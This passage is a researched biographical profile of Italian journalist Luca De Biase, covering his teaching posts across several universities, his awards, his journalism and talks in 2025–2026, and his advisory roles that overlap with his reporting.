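He has taught at seven or more universities, usually as a visiting or adjunct professor, but the dates are hard to establish because organisations seldom update their notes on him. Aspenia online, an international affairs site, lists a master's course run by Stanford and the Sant'Anna school in Pisa as part of his teaching. A Festival dell'Economia speaker's note from 2023 or later lists him as an adjunct professor at Pisa, Modena and Reggio Emilia, and Luiss.

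| University | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Bocconi, Milan | Digital media | Past; Dialoghi di Pistoia lists it in 2015 or later |
| Padua | Innovation journalism, digital media | Probably past; VareseNews has him teaching there in November 2016 |
| SISSA, Trieste | Journalism | Past by February 2023, according to Il Sole 24 Ore |
| Stanford and Sant'Anna | Media ecology | Listed around 2020; nothing later |
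| Pisa | Digital humanities, knowledge management | Uncertain |
| Modena and Reggio Emilia | Digital citizenship | Listed in 2023 or later; not confirmed since |
| Luiss, Rome | "Storia del futuro" (History of the future) | Current; De Biase mentioned it in September 2026 |

It is unclear whether De Biase still teaches at Pisa, because the notes conflict. He told the Senate in December 2021 that he taught there. By February 2023 the newspaper described the post in the past tense, but the festival still listed it as current. He may have stopped and started again, or the festival may have used an old text.

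De Biase received the James W. Carey Award in 2016. It honours an American scholar who argued that communication holds a community together as well as carrying messages across distances. The award therefore rewards reporting on how media shape a society, which suits De Biase's work. No source gives the jury's reasons or names a winning article.

According to Re-Imagine Europa, he also personally received the Premio Cultura di Rete in 2007, the Premio Web Italia and a Città Impresa prize for "makers of ideas" in 2012, and a media award from Assobiotec, the Italian biotechnology trade association, in 2016.

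### What he does in late 2026

De Biase is still a working journalist. His author page at Il Sole 24 Ore lists articles up to 22 July 2026, including a news report that month on a European code against AI-manipulated photos and videos. In February he made a podcast with Andrea Franceschi on the profits of Palantir, the American data company. His latest listed post on Crossroads, from 24 June, is about Giorgio Metta, a robotics researcher. In September he wrote on his personal blog that students would arrive for the Luiss course "in the next semester".

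He still speaks publicly about media ecology. FBK's *Those who speak poorly, think poorly and live poorly* (2025) describes a talk he gave on 19 November 2025 at the Bruno Kessler Foundation, which had financed Ahref's research more than a decade earlier. Riccardo Gallotti, who coordinates the European project AI4TRUST, interviewed him there.

He may well still hold his three other posts, but no page dated 2025 or 2026 confirms them. The Festival dell'Economia, in a note from 2023 or later, describes him as an author and voice on Rai Radio 3, the public broadcaster's cultural channel. The Senate listed him as director of Re-Imagine Europa's media ecology research network in December 2021, and SISSA did the same in a note from 2022 or later. In that note, SISSA also calls him editorial coordinator of Imminent, while Imminent calls him editorial director on an undated page.

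De Biase has advised governments on startups, digital policy and platforms while reporting on those subjects. He has also written about AI while working for a research centre owned by Translated, which sells language technology. Specialist journalists often take on such work, and nothing suggests that it influenced his articles. He has been open about much of it. Martini's interview mentions his government committee, and Imminent lists his newspaper job beside his post there. He also disclosed a relevant interest to the senators, telling them that as a journalist he had watched newspapers lose their advertising to the platforms he was criticising.

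The biography on the newspaper's own site includes the startup task force and the Chamber's commission but leaves out the hate speech group, Re-Imagine Europa and Imminent. No comment has turned up from De Biase or anyone else on how he combines these roles with his reporting, nor has any information on which of them were paid.
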